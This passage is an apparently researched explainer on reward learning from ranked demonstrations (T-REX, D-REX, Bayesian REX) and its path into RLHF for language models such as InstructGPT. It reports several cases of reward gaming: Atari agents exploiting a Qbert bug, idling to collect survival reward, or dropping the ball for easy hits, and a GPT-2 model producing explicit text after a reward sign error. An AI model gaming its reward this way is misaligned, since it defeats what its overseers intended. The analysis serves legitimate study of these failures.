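Other researchers had already found a very similar exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an agent that jumps off the pyramid to bait an enemy into following it. The agent gets the points for killing the enemy but, because of a known bug, doesn't lose a life, so it can continue until the time limit. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter had trained that agent on the true score with an evolutionary algorithm in *Back to Basics* (2018), and one of their three Qbert runs averaged 263,242 points. The loophole is in the game, so agents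 trained on the true score can find it too. Still, a high score in Qbert is poor evidence that T-REX worked out what the demonstrator was trying to do. T-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven other games.

### Novice players, and a learner that improves over time

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings of human novices from a public collection, again using 12 per game ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games: Qbert (6,869 points against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both are maze games in which the player has to collect things while avoiding enemies, so the failures resemble the one in Hero.

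A true score would not be available for the tasks that T-REX is meant for. Apart from a trial with crowd workers, Brown and colleagues tested one other source of rankings, which needs no judge. If a learner improves with practice, its later attempts are probably better than its earlier ones, so the order of its attempts can serve as the ranking. They tried this on three simulated robots that had to run forwards: a two-legged "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The demonstrations again came from a PPO agent partway through training, and the table gives the distance covered.

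| Task and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true reward | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Half-cheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Half-cheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
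| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking by time worked about as well as the true ranking for the half-cheetah and somewhat less well for the hopper. With the larger set of ant demonstrations, T-REX did far worse than the best demonstration under either ranking. But these demonstrations came from a learner training on the true reward, with an algorithm that usually improves fairly steadily. Ranking by time would be less reliable for a human beginner who picks up a bad habit, or who tries something new and gets worse for a while.

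In the earliest half-cheetah demonstrations, the robot crawls, and the agent trained on them crawls faster. Better demonstrations produced a better gait. With the nine worst demonstrations, T-REX covered 47 units, much farther than the best of them but far short of the 199 units covered by an agent trained directly on the true reward.

### How it compares with feedback during training

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX's Atari scores with those that Ibarz and colleagues had obtained using expert demonstrations and comparisons. T-REX did better in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest and worse in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. The paper's text mentions only Qbert and Seaquest as wins, but its table gives T-REX 221 in Breakout and the other method 85. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, while the other method did so in three of nine.

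That last comparison favours T-REX because its demonstrations were much worse. Brown and colleagues note that the expert's scores were on average 38 times as high as their own demonstrations' scores. In Seaquest, T-REX had to beat 600 points, compared with 101,120 for Ibarz and colleagues.

T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons, while Brown and colleagues put the total for Ibarz and colleagues' method at 3,400. The scores they quote for that method come from the full schedule of 6,800 labels, so the gap is even larger than they say. But each T-REX comparison covers two whole games, which take much longer to watch than the two 1.7-second clips in each of the other method's comparisons. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Brown and colleagues report their best run out of three, while Ibarz and colleagues report an average. The results show that a few rankings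 of whole games can be enough to learn a useful reward, but they don't show which method makes better use of a person's time.

The timing of the feedback is probably the more important difference. With T-REX, people don't have to be available while the agent trains, but they also can't correct the reward during training. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of training without such corrections by freezing their finished reward models and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with feedback throughout.

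Learning the entire reward in advance is convenient when only recorded data are available, and researchers still use T-REX for this. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward model from a ranked subset of recordings, uses it to assign rewards to the whole set, and trains a policy on that set without further play. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies T-REX's reward learning to recorded trajectories of AI agents that do office work, partly because the method accepts noisy rankings and ratings.

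### D-REX: a ranking made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations can be tedious, and it is hard when they are all about equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which learns from demonstrations without needing people to rank them. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's moves. It then makes worse versions of this policy by replacing some of its moves with random ones, and ranks a version's games lower the more random moves it makes.

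For Atari, they cloned a policy from ten unranked demonstrations and had it play with 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random moves. Twenty games at each noise level gave 100 recordings and 4,000 ranked pairs of recordings, from which they cut 40,000 pairs of clips. The rest of the procedure is the same as in T-REX. Events that become more common as the noise increases, such as losing the ball in Breakout, should get a low reward.

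The method assumes that the cloned policy plays better than chance and that noise makes it worse. Brown and colleagues checked this in seven Atari games and two robot tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. They still had to add some knowledge of their own, because the learned function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen collecting it. They fixed this by adding four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

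D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including both robot tasks. The table shows the Atari results and those of a control experiment in which the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. As with T-REX, the scores come from the best of three runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
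| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In BeamRider, Breakout and Qbert, control agents trained on the survival reward beat the best demonstration without using any demonstrations, so beating that demonstration is weaker evidence of a well-learned reward than it looks. (D-REX also exploited a known loophole in Qbert.) With the same PPO implementation and amount of training, T-REX scored far above the control in Breakout but well below it in BeamRider, with 3,336 points against 5,584. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, so an agent learns almost nothing from the survival reward. Both D-REX and T-REX beat their best demonstrations in those two games.

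The D-REX paper also gives a theoretical account of when a learner can do better than its demonstrator. This is guaranteed if

J* − J(D) > d + 2ε/(1 − γ).

J* is the expected return of the best possible policy and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, both measured with the true reward. d measures how much the trained policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200 times ε. The condition is easier to meet when the learned reward is more accurate or when the demonstrator is worse, which leaves more room for improvement. Nobody can check the condition for a real task, because that would require the true reward. A learner may also do better than its demonstrator even when the condition fails.

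Rankings also make the learned reward more accurate because they show how the options that weren't chosen compare. Suppose an expert chooses the first of three options. A reward of 1 for that option and 0 for the other two explains the choice perfectly, even if the second option is a disaster and the third merely mediocre. A ranking of all three shows that the third is better than the second, which matters if the first later becomes unavailable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each ranked pair excludes all the weightings that would put the two in the wrong order. A random pair excludes about half of the remaining wrong weightings, so k pairs leave about 1/2ᵏ of them, and seven pairs exclude about 99%. Real comparisons exclude fewer because many of them rule out the same weightings, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing such random pairs is infeasible in practice.

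Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that, with three trajectories, minimising its loss puts the middle trajectory's return exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would therefore lead to the same returns as 0%, 50% and 100%. T-REX uses the same loss, so this should apply to it too. If three games score 5, 6 and 100 points, nothing in their ranking would make T-REX place the second game's predicted return close to the first's. In practice, the network scores many clips with one set of weights, which limits how freely it can set each return.

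Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases in five Atari games and five robot tasks, and found an S-shaped curve. Their method estimates this curve and trains the reward to match it. On three robot tasks, the learned rewards had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for D-REX. The resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. They did not train Atari agents this way, but the robot results suggest that D-REX loses useful information by ignoring how much noise it added.

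Two papers from 2026 raise further objections. *Imitating the Imperfect* questions whether noise always makes a policy worse in more complex tasks, and points out that agents trained on a fixed reward may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* constructs a one-step decision problem and a finite data set for which every reward that minimizes T-REX's loss leads to a suboptimal choice. D-REX fails on the same example. Fitting the reward more thoroughly therefore can't always fix the problem, though a constructed example doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

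### Bayesian REX: many rewards instead of one

T-REX produces a single reward function, although many others may fit the ranking about as well. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed a version that samples many plausible reward functions. The spread of the sample shows how uncertain the reward still is.

Earlier Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning methods have to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which would take more than ten hours per candidate for an Atari game. With ranked demonstrations, evaluating a candidate only requires computing its returns for the recordings and the Bradley–Terry probability of the ranking. Bayesian REX makes this even faster by training the network once and then freezing everything except its last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of 64 learned features,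 so a recording's return is the weighted sum of its feature totals, which only need to be computed once.

The sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the change makes the ranking more probable, it is accepted. Otherwise, it is accepted with a probability equal to the ratio of the ranking's new probability to its old one. The weights the method visits form the sample. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 candidate rewards took about five minutes on a laptop.

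Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX with T-REX's demonstrations in five games, training agents on the average of the sampled rewards. These agents beat the best demonstration in all five. They scored higher than T-REX in BeamRider (5,505 against 3,336), Breakout (391 against 221) and Space Invaders (1,119 against 1,033), but lower in Enduro (488 against 587) and very slightly lower in Seaquest. The gains may come partly from the network's features, which Brown and colleagues trained using extra tasks, such as predicting the next image and the time between two images. They found that this worked better than using T-REX's loss alone.

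The sample can also help expose a policy that exploits the reward. In BeamRider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator stopped the game after nearly 100,000 steps. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best of four partly trained agents. However, its predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards. At the 5th percentile it was −1,557, compared with between 8 and 32 for the four agents.

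In Breakout this check worked less well, making an excellent policy look much riskier than a useless one. The useless policy never released the ball, yet its 5th-percentile return was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of the weakest real player. The excellent policy scored 401 points but had a 5th-percentile return of −370, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each policy to the ranking, the good one at the top and the useless one at the bottom, and drew a new sample. The 5th-percentile return changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the useless one. This corrected the error, but someone had to watch the new policies play first, as the annotators had done throughout training in the systems of 2017 and 2018.

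## How did the method reach language models, and which Atari work did it come from?

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. This makes it a policy, like a game-playing agent, except that its input is the text so far instead of the screen and its output is a token instead of a joystick move. A summary or a helpful reply has no built-in score, so reinforcement learning on text needs another source of reward. Researchers had often used automatic measures, such as how closely the wording of a machine's summary matches a person's, but these track quality only roughly. In three papers between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers used a learned reward model instead. The third paper introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

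### Continuing a story in a chosen style

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. During pretraining, it had learned to write fairly natural English by predicting the next token in a large collection of web pages. For their first two tasks, they trained it further on books, then had it continue short excerpts by 24 tokens. Annotators saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one in one task and the most vividly descriptive one in the other.

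The reward model began as a copy of this language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The Atari reward models started from random weights, so they had to learn from a few thousand comparisons both how to interpret the screen and how to score it. A pretrained language model already represents much of a sentence's meaning, so the labels mainly have to teach it which sentences people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues trained on each label only once to avoid overfitting, whereas the 2017 Atari system reused each label hundreds of times.

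They also tried to use one network as both reward model and policy, which would have saved computation. This failed because they had at most 60,000 reward labels but two million continuations for the policy, and the reward model overfitted when they repeated its labels often enough to match.

With 5,000 labels per task, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made little difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to maximise its score from a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so asking people was worthwhile even for something as simple as cheerfulness.

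The summaries were less successful. People preferred summaries from the model trained with 60,000 labels to those from a model trained on human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% for news articles. But the model trained with labels had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and people liked its summaries slightly less than the source's first three sentences.

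### A penalty for drifting away

An Atari agent trained only on comparisons starts with random play and has nothing worth preserving, but a pretrained language model can lose its ability to write. Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a penalty. They kept an untouched copy of the starting model, the reference model, and trained the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The policy being trained gives the response probability π(y | x), and the reference model gives it probability ρ(y | x). The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

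Suppose a response has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 2, 1 and 1.5, so the whole response is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11. Subtracting this from a reward model score of 2 gives 1.89.

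For the happiness task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 10. This means that a continuation sampled from the policy is, on geometric average, about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so modest changes in token probabilities add up to a very different style.

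The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained on the review classifier's score produced strings of pleasant words such as "Love this ride instantly". The penalty preserved fluency even when a coding error later reversed the sign of the reward. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned overnight to write fluent, sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings.

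Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty, which did not come from the Atari work, to two papers by Natasha Jaques and co-authors. The 2017 paper fine-tuned models with rewards based on music theory, and the 2019 paper applied the same approach to dialogue, with a reward based on people's implicit preferences.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with larger models built like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. They first trained a model to reproduce the summaries that the posts' writers had added. They then used copies of this model as the starting points for the policy and the reward model, and as the reference model for the KL penalty. Annotators compared two summaries at a time instead of four.

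The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the people who wrote the posts, so the annotators saw a wider range of quality than the policy alone would have produced. In the 2017 Atari system, both clips had come from the agent's own play. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, 64,832 comparisons in total, and after each batch they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

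They asked people to choose between a model's summary and the one by the post's writer. People preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to reproduce human summaries. The feedback models tended to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

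This was far more expensive than the 2017 Atari work, where labels and computing for one game had cost about $60. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of annotators' time, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. They could not afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if annotators had written good summaries for the model to imitate. The comparison of 61% with 43% therefore shows that human feedback improved on imitating what Reddit users had written, but not whether comparing summaries is a better use of an annotator's time than writing them.

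### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask for, such as stories, lists of ideas and answers to questions. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and training had three stages:

1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This data set covers about 13,000 prompts.
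2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the models' responses to the same prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learns from the rankings. This data set covers 33,000 prompts.
3. The imitating model from the first stage trains with PPO to raise the reward model's score, less a KL penalty. This stage uses 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate examples. The reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because in a ranking of nine each response appears in eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, so that the network scores each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in. They also divided the loss by the number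 of pairs, which stops a ranking of nine from counting for more than a ranking of four.

Contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from training the model to imitate the contractors' responses, which already produced a clear gain over GPT-3, and reinforcement learning from human feedback added another.

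Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data.

### What stayed the same and what changed

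Much of the design changed when the method moved to language models, but the loss function hardly did. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. use the Bradley–Terry loss from the Atari work, replacing the sum of rewards along a clip with a single score for each response.

| | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | T-REX, Atari | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
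| Items compared | Two clips of 1.7 seconds | 12 whole games, ranked | Four texts, best one picked | Two summaries | Four to nine responses, ranked |
| Same starting point or prompt | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward arrives | At every step | At every step | Once per response | Once per response | Once per response |
| Reward model starts from | Random weights | Random weights | GPT-2 | A model trained to summarise | A fine-tuned GPT-3 |
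| Labels | 5,500 pairs per game | At most 66 pairs per game | 5,000 picks for style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 pairs | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Reward model refitted | Throughout policy training | Never | 19 times, or never in the offline runs | Between batches | Between rounds, if at all |

Comparisons between language-model responses are easier to interpret because both responses answer the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues could not rewind a game to an arbitrary point, so their two clips usually began in different situations. They acknowledged that this complicates the meaning of a preference. A clip may look good because the agent played well or because it started in a favourable position. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, so in this respect the language work is closer to Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method, which compared short trajectories from the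 same starting state.

Pretraining changed what a reward model has to learn from the labels, and a larger pretrained network helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Hand-made features can still help. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models with the same kind of pairwise loss on a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They added four measurements to each model's input: the length of the response, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. The best result rose from below 0.74 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

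### From many rewards to one

In Atari, people judged whole clips but the agent needed a reward at every step, so the method had to assume that the rewards of the steps add up to the quality of the clip. With language models, people judge the complete response and the policy receives a reward for all of it, so the method doesn't have to assume that the quality of a response is the sum of the quality of its tokens. That assumption would not suit, for example, an argument whose last line contradicts the rest.

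Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The policy receives a prompt and responds, the reward model gives the response one score, and the episode ends. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. An Atari move does affect later play, so the agent has to weigh points now against a better position later. Much of what makes Atari hard for reinforcement learning, such as having to find a key before any points are available, is absent from the language-model set-up.

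Inside a response there is still a sequence of decisions, because the policy picks one token at a time. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a step in PPO, with no discount for later rewards. The reward for token t is

−β log [π(token t) / ρ(token t)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token.

The penalty can be split across tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the three-token example above, the penalties are 0.07, 0 and 0.04. The reward model's score of 2 comes only at the end and doesn't show which token was responsible for it. PPO handles this with a second network, the value function, which estimates from an unfinished response what the total reward will be. If the estimate rises after a token, that token was probably a good choice. Stiennon and colleagues started the value function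 from a copy of the reward model, as did Ouyang and colleagues.

A standard reward model produces a number after every token, but training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested seven ordinary reward models and found that the other numbers mean little. When judged by the number halfway through each response, the models picked the better of two responses 48% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When judged by the number at the last token, they were right 84% to 94% of the time.

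Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the output at every token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. The two terms are smallest when each output equals the average final score of responses that begin the same way. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60% to 89%, and accuracy at the end was unchanged. The smallest model gained less, rising from 48% to 64% at the halfway point. Nikulkov also shows a response that lists the Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The ordinary reward model's output fluctuates throughout, while the new model's output falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

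This brings back something like the Atari reward, because the change in output from one token to the next works as a reward for that token, and the changes add up to the final score. But the Atari reward model values what happens at a step, whereas Nikulkov's output is a forecast that depends on which model will finish the response. A poor sentence lowers the forecast only a little if that model usually recovers from it. The forecasts are also less precise than labels for individual steps. On a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the best earlier method trained only on final answers. A much larger model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3.

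PPO's value function has to forecast the final reward. Nikulkov used one network as both the reward model and the value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without making the language model worse.

### What the language work took from Atari

The method reached language models from the 2017 Atari system by Christiano and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow that work in asking people to pick the best of several options, and they describe their contribution as "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation", with pretraining and the KL penalty added. Three people worked on both papers: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown (not the Daniel Brown of T-REX). Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, another of Ziegler's co-authors, had also worked on the 2018 Atari system that combined demonstrations with comparisons.

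Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF even more explicitly to simulated robots and Atari games, citing both the 2017 and the 2018 paper, and call InstructGPT a direct application of the method to language. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and Leike was one of the two team leads for InstructGPT.

Stiennon and colleagues give the Atari work less credit. They say they follow Ziegler and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and co-authors, who had learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. They attribute their reward modelling approach to learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order results using people's ratings or clicks. They mention the Atari papers only as "a related line of research". This seems to understate the Atari work's influence, since Christiano led the team. But the pairwise loss did not originate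 in the Atari work, and language researchers had their own reasons to learn a reward from people. The Atari work's particular contribution was making the idea work with deep networks.

DeepMind, which had worked with OpenAI on both Atari papers, also applied the method to language. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to answer questions with quotations from web pages. They say that their fine-tuning follows Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues, and that their reward model was trained with the 2017 approach. They went through six cycles of collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy. People judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to one set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation.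 This is evidence that a second laboratory's language work descended from the Atari work, but not that the laboratory discovered the method independently, since Irving was an author here too.

There is no documented influence of T-REX on the language-model work. T-REX appeared in April 2019, five months before the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, so they could have known about it. But neither they, nor Stiennon and colleagues, nor Ouyang and colleagues cite it. Brown and colleagues write that T-REX builds on the work of Christiano and colleagues, and they based its reward network on the one Ibarz and colleagues used. On this evidence, T-REX and the language-model work both built on Christiano and colleagues' work, and the language-model work did not come from T-REX. The missing references don't prove that nobody at OpenAI had read the T-REX paper.

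InstructGPT is nevertheless closer to T-REX than to the 2017 system in two ways. Both split rankings into pairs, and both finish the reward model before the policy starts training on it. Ouyang and colleagues say that the second and third stages can alternate, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only learned to imitate. T-REX likewise learned from games that other policies had played before its own agent began to play. However, InstructGPT's contractors ranked the same responses that went into the loss, while T-REX cut its games into clips and gave each clip the rank of the game it came from.

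The OpenAI papers explain both the rankings and the frozen reward model without reference to T-REX. Ouyang and colleagues introduced rankings to collect comparisons faster. The frozen reward model came from problems that Ziegler and colleagues had when they collected labels during training, as the Atari system had done. A fault in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and bad labels often entered the reward model before anyone noticed them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, and noted that a 2016 study of dialogue had reached similar conclusions. Stiennon and colleagues then adopted batches, and Ouyang and colleagues followed their method.

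InstructGPT's order of training (imitation, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning) looks most like the system of Ibarz and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues cite that earlier paper, but only for the origin of RLHF. For the procedure, they refer to Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues, and the latter had already begun with imitation. The KL penalty also has a rough counterpart in the 2018 system, whose extra loss term kept the agent close to the expert's moves throughout training. That term applied only to situations in the expert's recordings, whereas the KL penalty applies to every response the policy writes. Since the KL penalty is credited to Jaques and co-authors, this is also a similarity rather than a documented case of borrowing.

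## What does each method assume about the people who rank?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes an idealised annotator who has a score in mind for every step of each clip, adds up the scores and usually picks the clip with the higher total, making more mistakes when the totals are close. If several annotators work on one task, the formula also assumes that their scores are the same. The clips must also show everything that affects the scores.

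T-REX's main Atari experiments met most of these conditions by design. The ranking covered 12 plays of one game and followed the game's own score, which is a sum of points. Because it was a single list, it couldn't contradict itself. InstructGPT's contractors instead produced separate small rankings for thousands of prompts, which ranged from stories to factual questions. Each ranking is consistent in itself, but a contractor may prefer the shorter of two stories for one prompt and the longer for the next. A story also has no known score to check a ranking against.

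The Atari systems of 2017 and 2018 lie in between. Several contractors compared clips of the same game, and the researchers could check the contractors' answers against the game's score, which makes Atari useful for studying how people depart from the formula.

### How many mistakes can the reward model tolerate?

Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, assumed that 10% of answers are random. With this assumption, the predicted probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the predicted chance of a wrong answer is at least 5% for any pair.

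If the predicted returns of two clips differ by 5 and the annotator picks the lower one, this change reduces the loss from 5.0 to 2.9. It reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to that difference even more, from 0.99 to 0.11, so an answer that contradicts a confident prediction has little effect on the reward model. That helps if the annotator made a slip, but it slows down correction if the prediction was wrong.

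The contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues gave wrong answers in 5% to 10% of comparisons. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers made their labelling program give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates similar to the contractors' made little difference in most games but clearly worsened the agent's play in Montezuma's Revenge. Each wrong label probably matters more in that game because so few pairs of clips contain any points.

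Brown and colleagues ran a similar test of T-REX on the simulated hopper. They took a correct ranking of nine demonstrations and repeatedly swapped neighbours at random. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs (about five of 36) were in the wrong order. This was mild noise, because a few swaps between neighbours mainly reverse demonstrations of similar quality and still leave a consistent ranking.

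For Atari, Brown and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read a short description of each game's goal, watched two of that game's 12 recordings side by side, and either chose the better performance or answered "not sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs with a tied vote or a majority for "not sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

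| Game | Correct pairs | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

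(The paper's text gives the lowest accuracy as 63%, but its table has 58.6% for Enduro.)

With the crowd's answers, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, although the workers got well over 15% of the pairs wrong in most of them. In Enduro the workers got about 34 of 58 pairs right, hardly better than guessing, and the agent scored nothing. The result in Hero is little evidence about the workers, because T-REX also failed there with a perfect ranking.

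In the other games, the workers' accuracy was a poor predictor of whether T-REX succeeded. It succeeded in BeamRider with 63% of the pairs ranked correctly and failed in Pong with 80%. The BeamRider result is weaker evidence of tolerance to noise than it looks, because the game may not need an accurate reward. In the D-REX experiments, a reward for survival alone was enough to beat much better demonstrations than these. Brown and colleagues regard the crowd's accuracy as a worst case, because the workers had not given the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random.

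The crowd's answers also may not form a ranking. A majority can prefer recording A to B, B to C and C to A. The loss function can still be computed for such a cycle, but no set of returns can match all three answers. If these are the only data, the best fit gives the three recordings equal returns.

### When annotators coach the agent

Some answers that look like mistakes are deliberate. People who watch an agent learn tend to reward steps in the right direction, even if those steps earn no points. This is called reward shaping. In the 2017 experiments, it helped with overtaking in Enduro and with the upright "ants". Ibarz and colleagues think it also explains why human labels worked better than the program's labels in BeamRider.

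Shaping did harm in three other games. The contractors in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues also found that annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

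Shaping is risky because an agent may be able to collect the reward for an intermediate step repeatedly without reaching the goal. In Enduro, a car that keeps closing in on other cars will usually overtake them, so rewarding the approach also encourages overtaking. But in Breakout, a player can hit the ball many times without breaking many bricks.

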